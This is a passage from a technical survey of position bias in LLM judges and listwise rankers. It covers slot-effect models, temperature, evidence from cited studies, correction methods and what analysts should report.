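If the model in the example writes B after A with probability 0.667 instead of 0.571, then $D = \ln 2 - \ln \tfrac43 = \ln 1.5$. The cause could be drift, since B comes directly after A in the list, or a slot 1 effect that disappears at the second stage. The analyst can separate the two by starting the answer with B's label and reading the probabilities of the next label. No response comes after B in the list, so drift would give $D = 0$ for A against C, whereas the loss of the slot 1 effect would again give $\ln 1.5$. A list of five responses gives five second-stage distributions, one for each forced winner.

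Some probability will go to tokens that are not labels, or to the label already written, so the analyst should renormalise over the labels still available. A judge can also favour certain labels regardless of their slot, which is a reason to shuffle labels separately from slots. A limited search found no published result of this test for a listwise judge.

### When the judge reasons first

The prediction applies to judges that answer immediately. Many judges write out their reasoning first, which usually settles the whole ranking before they write the first label. The label probabilities are then close to 0 or 1 and only reflect the decision already made. The order of the labels also doesn't show the order in which the judge decided, because it may have ruled out the worst response first, or compared pairs, and still listed the best first.

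Sampling many answers does not restore the prediction. If $z$ stands for the reasoning text, the probability of a ranking $r$ under display order $d$ is a mixture:

$$P(r \mid d) = \sum_z P(z \mid d)\,P(r \mid z, d)$$

Suppose a judge's reasoning on some prompt leads to the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. B never comes first, so under Plackett-Luce, C would come second whenever A comes first, but B always comes second. The mixture alone breaks the Plackett-Luce rule, without any slot effect or reference order, even if each piece of reasoning leads to a perfectly consistent choice.

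Reasoning does not reliably remove position bias either. In one data set that Liu and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model trained to reason before answering, picked the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on pairs it saw in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a judge prefers the same response in both orders. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did so 76% of the time on a general benchmark and 84% on one about software development, compared with 76% and 80% for GPT-4o.

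### What sampling temperature changes

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the temperature $T$ divides all the scores before they become probabilities. If the score of a label at temperature 1 is the response's utility plus its slot effect, then

$$P(i \text{ chosen from } S) = \frac{e^{(u_i + \beta_{d(i)})/T}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{(u_j + \beta_{d(j)})/T}}$$

Halving the temperature doubles both the slot effects and every difference in utility, so their ratio stays the same. Slot effects from runs at different temperatures are comparable only after the analyst multiplies each by its run's temperature $T$. This holds when the model writes labels without reasoning first. If it does reason first, the temperature also changes which arguments it writes, so the effect on the ranking may not be a simple rescaling.

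At temperature zero the highest score always wins, so a slot effect changes the winner only if it exceeds the difference in utility. Suppose that at temperature 1, output A has twice the weight of output B, and slot 1 triples an output's weight.

| Temperature | A wins from slot 1 | A wins from slot 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.710 | 0.449 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.400 | 0.629 |
| 0.5 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.640 |
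| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.165 | 0.582 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A judge with a clear preference for A can thus look indifferent at temperature zero, since the slot decides every comparison.

There is disagreement about what order effects mean. *Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets them as a way for models to express indifference when a prompt forces a choice. Its evidence is that order effects become rare in larger models, and that fitted utilities predict held-out choices better when the fit averages over both orders. But averaging would also improve predictions if order were overriding a real but weak preference.

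In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) used temperature to tell these cases apart. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between pairs of colours for a child's room. Each model was given one pair at each of four levels of quality, making twelve pairs in all. At temperature zero, the models chose the same slot at least 98% of the time for every pair. At temperature 1, with 50 calls in each order, eight of the twelve pairs showed a significant preference for one colour. Order had hidden a preference in those eight cases, as in the bottom row of the table. The proportion is weak evidence about judges in general, because Yin and colleagues had selected pairs in which neither colour consistently won.

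### Rankings of model responses

The most useful figures on full rankings come from *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), in which GPT-5.2 ranked answers from five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 3,000 questions. It ranked each set of answers five times at temperature zero, in a new random order each time. Without any order effect, each display position would hold the winner in 20% of the 15,000 rankings. The actual shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, a log ratio of 0.22.

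Chance is not a plausible explanation. Even if the other three slots had identical shares, these two alone would give a chi-squared statistic of about 76 with four degrees of freedom. The effect is still small, though. The correlation between slot and rank was 0.047, so on a straight-line fit an answer in slot 5 ranked about 0.19 places lower than one in slot 1. Constant slot effects of this size would hardly affect a comparison of the five models over shuffled lists.

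Order may have mattered more in individual lists than these averages suggest. Two rankings of the same answers had a mean Kendall's tau of 0.776, so they ordered about 11% of the pairs differently. If a fixed advantage for earlier slots caused all of these differences, the answer shown earlier would rank higher in 56 to 61% of pairs, depending on how far apart two slots must be for the advantage to matter. The correlation of 0.047 corresponds to only about 52%. Either GPT-5.2 gave varying answers to identical prompts despite the temperature setting, or order pushed the ranking in different directions on different questions, which a single set of slot effects for the judge cannot represent.

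Shi and colleagues covered more judges but fewer lists. They collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges, nearly all on pairs. In the listwise part, four judges picked the best of three responses, with each response appearing once in each position. These judges weren't asked for a full ranking, so the results concern only the first stage. For the general benchmark, the table gives the share of cases in which a judge chose the same response in every order.

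| Judge | Pairs | Lists of three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Some of the drop occurs because three verdicts have to agree instead of two. The direction of the bias in lists is harder to interpret, because Shi and colleagues counted a choice of slot 1 as favouring the early response and a choice of slot 2 or 3 as favouring a late one. A judge that picked slots at random would therefore seem to favour late responses, which may partly explain the late preference they report for three of the four judges.

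They found that judges were more consistent when the responses differed more in quality, in lists as well as in pairs. A constant slot effect would produce this pattern, because a fixed boost changes the winner only when the responses are close in quality. But the direction of the bias depended on the task. In pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 were both almost balanced on the general benchmark, but on the software benchmark Claude clearly favoured the second response and GPT-4 leaned towards the first. The slot effects therefore need to differ by task as well as by judge.

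On four data sets, Liu and colleagues found that adding a position term for each judge lowered log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 14 to 23% on held-out pairwise verdicts. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, judges chose among five rubric scores instead of responses, and the positions they favoured also differed between judges.

For lists of four responses, the study by Yuan and Yuan allows a rough estimate of how much of the order effect a slot term could capture. Averaging over a rotation cancels any effect that depends only on a response's own slot, and it left 6.0 to 10.8% of the variance due to order in their five judges. Order effects can follow 23 independent patterns. Three depend only on the response's own slot, and a rotation fails to cancel five of the other 20. If the variance from those 20 patterns were spread evenly among them, they would account for 24 to 43% of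 the variance due to order, and slots would account for the other 57 to 76%. That favours slot effects as the main term in the model. However, the calculation lets each response on each prompt have its own slot effects, and the humour study described at the start shows how much these can vary from one setting to another.

The limited search found no listwise test of the models released in late 2026. The nearest evidence is *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (October 2026), in which fairly recent models gave verdicts with two options. They favoured the first option by 2.1 percentage points on average, and 82.7% of model-question pairs received the same verdict in all 33 draws. But the effect can depend on the answer format, so a slot effect estimated with one prompt format may have the wrong sign for another. One model, gpt-5-mini, leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when restating its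 verdict freely, but towards the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points in a yes-or-no question.

### Recommenders with long lists

Most studies of longer lists are about recommenders, which rank films or products for a user. The items are short descriptions instead of full responses, and the models are usually small, so the effects may differ in size for judges.

In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to rank 25 films. They then moved one irrelevant film through all 25 slots while keeping the others in the same order. The film did best in slots somewhat before the middle and worse in the first slot and the last ones. Its mean rank differed by 3.09 places between the best slot and the worst. If the films were equally good, the slot effects would differ by roughly 0.5, which would multiply the film's weight by about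 1.7. If the films differed in quality, the true difference in slot effects would be larger.

The shape of the curve suggests modelling position with separate slot effects or a smooth curve with a peak, rather than a straight line from top to bottom. The range was only 0.71 places for a model that reads the list in both directions at once. That model also differed in size and training, so the comparison does not show that reading direction caused the bias.

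Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small models lists of films and books, each in 20 different orders. They took each ranking from the probabilities of the items' labels instead of having the model write it out. This method gives the same ranking every time for the same prompt, so all differences between an uncorrected model's rankings of a list came from the order. With 25 items, the mean Kendall's tau between rankings of the same list was 0.58 to 0.70, so changing the order reversed an average of 15 to 21% of the pairs. In the cases they plotted by slot, items shown early were less likely to reach the top five than items shown later.

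They also tested a method that uses a calibration run to correct for slot effects. It made the chances of reaching the top five much more even across slots, but for the same model and films, its rankings of the same list in different orders hardly agreed, with a tau of 0.12. This combination should not occur if slot effects are constant, because equal chances of a high rank across shuffled lists would then mean that the slot effects are equal and order has no influence. A ranker can therefore give every slot a similar chance of a high rank and still be influenced by order.

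It is weaker evidence about how language models judge, because some of the inconsistency may come from the correction itself. The method updates its estimates with the top item from at most ten reshuffled lists, which leaves the order of most of the 25 items barely determined. Bito and colleagues' measure of how far a preference changes between regions of the list has a similar weakness. It takes the largest gap between up to nine combinations of regions, but 20 orders give only about two rankings for each combination, so random variation alone would make the gap large.

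### Slot effects that change direction

*Fragile Preferences* contains the clearest evidence against modelling position bias as the same amount added to every response in a slot. Yin and colleagues tested models on colours and on résumés at four levels of quality. When both options were good, the models tended to choose the first, and when both were poor, the second. The preference switched at different levels for different models. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured the first résumé only at the highest level, while Llama 3 8B favoured it at the top two.

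The model in which quality counts for more in some slots than in others can reproduce a preference for the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. A constant slot effect cannot, because it gives slot 1 the same advantage whether both options are good or bad. Suppose quality counts in full in slot 1 and half as much in slot 2, with no other slot effect. Two good options with utility 1 then have values of 1 and 0.5, and the first wins 62% of the time. Two poor options with utility −1 have values of −1 and −0.5, and the second wins 62% of the time. Fitting this model requires the utilities of good and poor options to be on one scale, so the analyst needs some lists that contain both, or an outside measure of quality.

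Satisficing predicts the same switch, with slot 1 favoured when the options are good and the final slot when they are poor. In a list of three, a satisficing ranker reaches the middle slot only after rejecting the first, so the middle slot can never be the most popular when the options are equally good. But GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero always chose the middle colour at one of the lower quality levels, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83% of the time at the lowest. At one level, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle colour and split its choices evenly between the first and last. Explaining these patterns requires a separate effect for each slot as well as the interaction with quality.

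The direction of the bias can also vary among prompts of the same kind. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) had three unnamed models compare pairs of answers, 12 times in each order. On one data set, one model gave the same verdict every time for only 37% of the pairs. It leaned towards the answer shown first in 30% and towards the one shown second in 33%. Its average slot effect would be close to zero, although order influenced its verdicts on most pairs.

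A second result suggests that the additive form may still be right within a single pair. For nearly all pairs, at least one of the two orders produced the same verdict in all 12 repetitions; the exceptions made up 0.7 to 6.3% of the pairs. If the slot effect simply adds to the difference in utility, the two work together in one order and against each other in the other, so one order should give a firm verdict. A natural model for such a judge therefore keeps the average slot effects and adds a deviation for each prompt:

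$$u_i + \beta_{d(i)} + b_{m,d(i)}$$

Here $b_{m,k}$ is the deviation of slot $k$ on prompt $m$, and the analyst assumes these deviations are normally distributed with mean zero. The standard deviation of $b$ measures how much display order matters beyond its average effects. Estimating it requires several display orders for each prompt, because a single ranking cannot separate the deviations from response quality.

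### Removing an option and reversing the question

Plackett-Luce also assumes that the odds of ranking one response above another do not depend on the other responses in the list. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, tested a version of this assumption on five models that are now old. The models ranked the four possible answers to 1,140 exam questions at temperature zero, then ranked them again with one answer removed. On a scale where 100 means the remaining answers kept their order, GPT-4o scored about 80 when a wrong answer was removed and 66 when the correct one was. The other models scored 65 to 77 in the first case and 50 to 63 in the second.

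At temperature zero, fixed utilities without slot effects would give 100. But removing an answer also moves the ones below it up a slot, so constant slot effects could account for some of the changes. The wrong answers may also have been nearly tied, so that a small shift would reorder them. In the later test by Rajput and colleagues, independence also failed, but only partly.

Zhao and colleagues also asked the models to rank the same answers from worst to best. Once reversed, this ranking matched the first completely for 45% of the questions with GPT-4o and for 28 to 34% with the other models. Fixed utilities would again give a complete match at temperature zero, even if some slots made an answer seem better. A slot that attracted attention without making its answer seem better would prevent a complete match. Near-ties or a misreading of the instruction could also prevent one, and distinguishing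 these explanations would require estimating slot effects separately for each task.

A single set of utilities may also fail to describe newer models' choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50, including jokes and people in moral dilemmas. If each item has a single utility, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models' choices broke this rule more often than random noise would explain, even with the prompt and display order fixed.

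A slot effect can remain even when the order is fixed, because one item in each pair still comes first. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.2, the first item gets a bonus of 1, and every pair appears in alphabetical order. Then A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Fixed utilities and a constant slot effect are enough to produce this cycle, so the test should include a position term before a cycle is treated as evidence against fixed utilities.

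Chawla and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which each model switches between several internally consistent orderings. Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models often predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model, and the effective number of orderings ranged from one to almost five, depending on the model and the task. A judge whose reasoning sometimes ends in A, B, C and sometimes in C, B, A has the same structure. The equivalent for listwise judges is a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, each with its own slot effects. Fitting this mixture to repeated rankings in shuffled orders would show whether the slots affect choices within each ordering or affect which ordering the judge adopts.

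## Correcting rankings and reporting the bias

The simplest way to handle position bias is to shuffle every list, count the wins and ignore the display order. If slot effects are constant, one judge's win counts will rank the responses correctly given enough lists, but they will understate how far apart the responses are. This matters when an analyst combines several judges, turns rankings into rewards, or reports the chance that one model beats another.

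### What averaging win rates loses

Suppose two responses differ in utility by 1, and the judge adds 1.5 to the utility of whichever comes first. This slot effect is on the log scale, so it multiplies a weight by about 4.5 and is much stronger than the factor of 1.5 in the running example. The better response wins 92.4% of the time from slot 1 and 37.8% from slot 2:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+1.5)}} = 0.924, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-1.5)}} = 0.378$$

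The average win rate is 65.1%, which an unbiased judge would produce if the utilities differed by only 0.62. Adding more shuffled pairs makes the 0.62 estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 1.

Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem. They are 2.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other. The slot effect is added in one order and subtracted in the other, so it cancels in the average, which is exactly 1.

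The approximate shrinkage factor of Liu and colleagues, $1 - D^2$, nearly matches the exact calculation. Here $D$ is the judge's net preference for the first of two *equally good* responses, which is $\tanh(1.5/2) = 0.635$, so the factor is 0.60. Using the difference between 92.4% and 37.8% as $D$ would wrongly give a factor of 0.70, because those responses are not equally good.

The formula is exact only as the difference in quality approaches zero. Larger differences shrink less:

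| True difference | Average win rate | Apparent difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 65.1% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 79.7% | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 90.3% | 2.23 | 0.74 |

The apparent differences in utility are therefore not additive. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, the averaged win rates imply a difference of 0.62 for each of those pairs, but 1.37 rather than 1.24 between A and C. Cai and colleagues describe this misfit, and multiplying every utility by a constant cannot fix it.

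For longer lists, the analyst needs the probability $p_r(i)$ that response $i$ comes first in list $r$. If the $K$ lists are rotations, each response stands in each slot once, and

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \log p_r(i) = u_i + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every response. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 and a slot 1 effect of 1.5 on the log scale, A, B and C win 50.8%, 30.9% and 18.2% of the time over the three rotations, so A seems only 2.8 times as strong as C. Averaging the logarithms gives the correct ratio of 4.

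*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes an ensemble that combines rotations by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. The ensemble first divides out an estimate of the model's preference for each position. This step has no effect in a complete rotation, because every response appears in every position and the preferences cancel.

Averaging log-odds requires token probabilities, because a verdict alone has no finite log-odds. A single probability near zero can also dominate the average, and such probabilities are common when the judge reasons before answering.

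### Fitting slot terms

When the judge returns only rankings, the analyst can fit the slot model instead, which needs no extra calls and can correct for unequal display orders. In a calculation by Liu and colleagues, the judge has a position effect of 1 and the better response appears first in only 40% of pairs. Without a position term, the estimated influence of quality is 0.53 of its true value, compared with about 0.8 when the orders are balanced. Including the term recovers the true value in both cases.

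Omitting position can also change which judges and models look best. Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 pairwise judgments from four data sets. On three of them, adding a position term changed which three judges seemed least sensitive to quality, and so which judges would be dropped by a rule that removes the worst. On the benchmark MT-Bench, adding the term moved first place from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which human votes on the same responses also ranked first. It improved predictions of individual human votes only slightly, lowering log loss from 0.569 to 0.560.

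In the OSCAR simulations, collecting more data did not correct for bias. The simulated judges had position and length biases, as well as a family bias, meaning they preferred models related to themselves. The 95% intervals from a statistical model without bias terms contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments, but only 36% of the time with 10,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong values. The full OSCAR model's intervals contained the true value 94 to 95% of the time. Treating judgments of the same prompt as independent reduced that to 83 or 84%.

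Adding a position term to the model recovers the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. The DIAL method of Cai and colleagues addresses both position bias and this difference. It estimates an order effect and a set of utilities for each judge, extracts the direction in which the judges' utilities agree, and uses a small number of human votes to set how far it follows that direction. Ranking 20 models from human votes alone requires estimating 19 differences in utility, but if the human utilities lie along the judges' shared direction, the votes are needed to estimate only one number.

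This restriction helps while human votes are scarce. Let $\Delta$ be the extra log loss per vote from forcing human preferences onto the judges' direction. For $n$ human votes on 20 models, Cai and colleagues' approximation favours the restricted estimate when $n\Delta$ is below 9, so a $\Delta$ of 0.01 would be tolerable up to about 900 votes. Beyond that, the human votes should count for more. DIAL sets the balance by approximating how well each setting predicts a vote left out of the fit.

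Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges on three benchmarks. In a test with five order-sensitive judges, they used one display order for almost every pair and reversed only 5%. Predictions of human votes became much worse when the model pooled the judges and ignored order, but stayed stable under DIAL. The human part of the model has no order term, so the experimenter still has to randomize the order in which people see the outputs. OSCAR and DIAL both model pairs, and although their equations extend naturally to Plackett-Luce, their measured gains may not carry over to lists.

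### Pooling several orders

Another approach is to show the judge the same list in several orders and combine the rankings it returns. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this by finding a central ranking, the one closest to all the rankings the judge returned.

The best evidence on lists of model responses comes from *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, PCFJudge, presents the same four responses to a judge in several orders, has the judge score and rank them by factual reliability each time, and averages the scores, ranks and first-place finishes. On 300 prompts with a known best response, GPT-5.4 picked that response 86.00% of the time with a single order and 91.33% after pooling. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 86.33% and 89.67%.

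Huang and colleagues describe these as results for seven orders, but they pool three separate runs of seven, or 21 calls per prompt. A single run gave smaller gains:

| Calls per prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.00% | 86.33% |
| 3, different orders | 89.33% | 87.00% |
| 7, different orders | 89.33% | 88.00% |
| 7, same order | 86.00% | 86.67% |
| 21, seven orders three times | 91.33% | 89.67% |

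Repeating the same order hardly helped, so the gain came mainly from varying the order. But one percentage point corresponds to only three prompts, and the evidence is weaker for Claude. In the 21-call comparison, pooling corrected 17 of Claude's choices and made seven correct ones wrong, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Seven orders also cannot place each of the four responses in every slot equally often. Four orders from a rotation or Williams square might work as well with fewer calls, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

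### Changing the judge itself

Developers who can train the judge may be able to reduce the bias once and then use a single order. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* for a 7-billion-parameter model that ranks 20 search results. Their method, DebiasFirst, uses inverse propensity weighting. They shuffled the results of 3,000 queries ten times each and counted how often an existing ranker moved a passage from each slot to each rank. During training, they divided the loss for each pair of passages by the frequencies of the two passages' moves, so that common moves counted for less. DebiasFirst also rotates the training lists so that relevant passages appear throughout them.

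On ten collections with shuffled input, the ordinary model averaged 49.8 and DebiasFirst 52.0, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how well a model fills the top ten ranks. The weighting or the rotated lists alone gave 51.9, so their benefits overlap almost completely. Rotating the training data is simpler, so it is the natural one to try first. Training took about seven hours on four graphics processors. DebiasFirst was slightly less accurate than some alternatives on lists whose relevant passage was already near the top.

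An architecture can also make the output independent of order. *Set-LLM* (2025) changes a language model's position encoding and attention so that the output provably stays the same when a set in the prompt is reordered. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) introduces InvariRank, a ranker that blocks attention between candidates and gives them all the same position numbers. On lists of 25 films, the mean Kendall's tau between its rankings of the same list presented in different orders was 0.988, compared with 0.886 for the same 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning. Ranking quality in the top ten fell from 0.849 to 0.817 on a scale from 0 to 1. Listwise judges are useful largely because they can use one answer to detect an error in another. InvariRank cannot do this because it scores each candidate separately.

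| Remedy | Tested on | Extra calls per list | Main assumption | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position term for each judge (Liu and colleagues) | Pairs | None | Constant effect for each judge | Log loss 14–23% lower |
| Position term and human votes (Cai and colleagues) | Pairs | None, but some human votes | Judges share something with people | Stable predictions with 5% of pairs reversed |
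| Seven orders (Huang and colleagues) | Lists of 4 | 6 | Errors differ between orders | 1.7 to 3.3 points of accuracy |
| Weighted, rotated training (Qiao and colleagues) | Lists of 20 | None after training | Access to the model's weights | 2.2 points on shuffled lists |
| Order-invariant ranker (Bito and colleagues) | Lists of 25 | None after training | Separate scoring is good enough | Tau from 0.886 to 0.988 |

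### Counting calls for four responses

Suppose a study has 1,000 prompts with four responses each.

| Procedure | Judge calls | Order effects removed |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffled order per prompt, with fitted slot effects | 1,000 | Average slot effects |
| Four orders for 100 prompts, one corrected order for the rest | 1,300 | Average slot effects |
| Four rotated orders per prompt | 4,000 | All slot effects, even if they vary by prompt |
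| All 24 orders per prompt | 24,000 | All order effects |

The second row follows a method from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). Averaging log-probabilities by slot instead of by response over a rotation cancels the utilities and leaves the slot effects. The analyst can estimate these effects on a few prompts and subtract them from the log-probabilities on the other prompts.

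If the aim is to compare four systems, new prompts are usually worth more than new orders. Let $V_p$ be the variance in a system's chance of winning that comes from the choice of prompt, and $V_o$ the variance that comes from display order. With $C$ calls on $C$ different prompts, these two sources give the average a variance of $(V_p + V_o)/C$. Rotations cover only $C/4$ prompts, and the variance is $4(V_p + fV_o)/C$, where $f$ is the share of order variance that a rotation leaves. In the experiment of Yuan and Yuan, $f$ was between 0.06 and 0.108. Rotations then do better only if

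$$V_o > \frac{3}{1-4f}\,V_p$$

so display order would have to cause at least four to five times as much variance as the choice of prompt. Few judges are likely to be that bad. One shuffled order and fitted slot effects are therefore the better choice, unless the study has run out of prompts.

A fitted correction is less suitable when the aim is to find the best response to each prompt, as in selecting training data, because it removes only the average slot effects. Suppose the slot effects on individual prompts vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then on about 8% of prompts, a corrected ranking from a single order will reverse two responses whose utilities differ by 1. With a standard deviation of 1, the figure is 24%. Averaging log-probabilities over four rotated orders cancels this variation too. Unlike a fitted correction, extra orders can also help when the average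 effects are close to zero but individual rankings still change, as with GPT-5.2 in the experiment described earlier.

A pilot of 100 rotated prompts takes 400 calls and can show which case applies. Evidence from multiple-choice questions favours running each prompt in extra orders. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Hanna and Feng in which rotating the options often improved accuracy, but two corrections that needed no answer key did not reliably do so.

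It may also be possible to run the extra orders only for the prompts that need them. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of four judges as they read a pair in one order. The classifier was better than a baseline without activations at predicting whether the verdict would change when the order was reversed. This method requires access to the judge's weights, and nobody appears to have tried it on longer lists.

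### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

All these remedies aim to make a ranking independent of display order, so they don't correct biases that are already independent of it, such as a preference for longer responses. Suppose A and B are equally good, but B is longer and the judge adds 1 to B's utility for its length. B has this advantage in every slot, so even a perfect correction for position will report that B is better by 1.

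*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that if every response has its own utility, collecting more comparisons cannot separate a preference for length from a real difference in quality. Adding any number to the utilities of the long responses and subtracting it from the length effect leaves every probability unchanged. The position effect doesn't have this problem because the same response can appear in different slots. The equivalent for length is to show the judge short and long versions of the same content. Without such pairs, the analyst needs some trusted labels.

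The bias can be extreme. When GPT-4o-mini compared pairs with equal content in the same study, it chose the more elaborate answer every time.

Accuracy and consistency can also move in opposite directions. When a judge's verdict on a pair changes with the order, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. If this happens on a share $f$ of pairs, and the judge is right on a share $a$ of the others, then

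$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{f}{2} + (1-f)\,a$$

A judge that changes its verdict on 20% of pairs and is right on 85% of the others has an accuracy of 78%, which is higher than that of a judge that never changes its verdict but is right on 65% of pairs.

In the recommender experiment of Bito and colleagues, for example, one small Llama model ranked lists of 25 films. Choosing one winner at a time from a reshuffled list gave a tau of 0.83 between rankings from different input orders, while the calibration method described earlier gave only 0.12. Yet the calibration method put a relevant film in the top five in 59% of lists, compared with 56% for the more consistent method.

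### What to report

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Design | Numbers of prompts, responses and lists; how the experimenter chose the orders; whether labels moved with slots; temperature; any imposed reference order |
| Slot effects | One estimate per slot, summing to zero, with 95% intervals from resampling whole prompts; separate estimates for each judge and task |
| Variation | Standard deviation of the slot effects between prompts, if the design allows an estimate |
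| Tests | Results for display order, copying, changes between stages, removal of a response, and slot by quality |
| Utilities | Values at an average slot, with intervals and the pairwise win probabilities they imply |
| Changes of winner | Share of prompts on which the winner changes between orders, next to the share for repeats of the same order |
| Accuracy | Agreement with trusted labels, averaged over orders, and the share of prompts the judge gets right in every order |

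If the slot effects sum to zero, the fitted $u_i$ is already the utility at an average slot. If quality counts more in some slots than in others, the analyst should multiply $u_i$ by the average of $1 + \delta_k$ over the slots.

The share of changed winners means little without the share that change when the order stays the same. In the running example, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and no position bias, two independent rankings of the same list have different winners 57% of the time. Real judges can also change their answers between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran judges ten times on 15 comparisons, each with an expected winner. Every judge picked the expected winner in eight of them, and two of the seven failures came from judges whose answers changed between runs.

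The report should include both the slot effects and how often the winner changes, because one can be small while the other is large. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, the judge with the least average bias towards any position in the rubric still chose a different top response on 21 to 38% of prompts when the order of the rubric changed.

Measurements of consistency should include some orders that the correction did not use. If the correction used rotations, for example, the experimenter should also reverse some lists, because rotating a list does not change its circular order and so cannot reveal the effects of that order.
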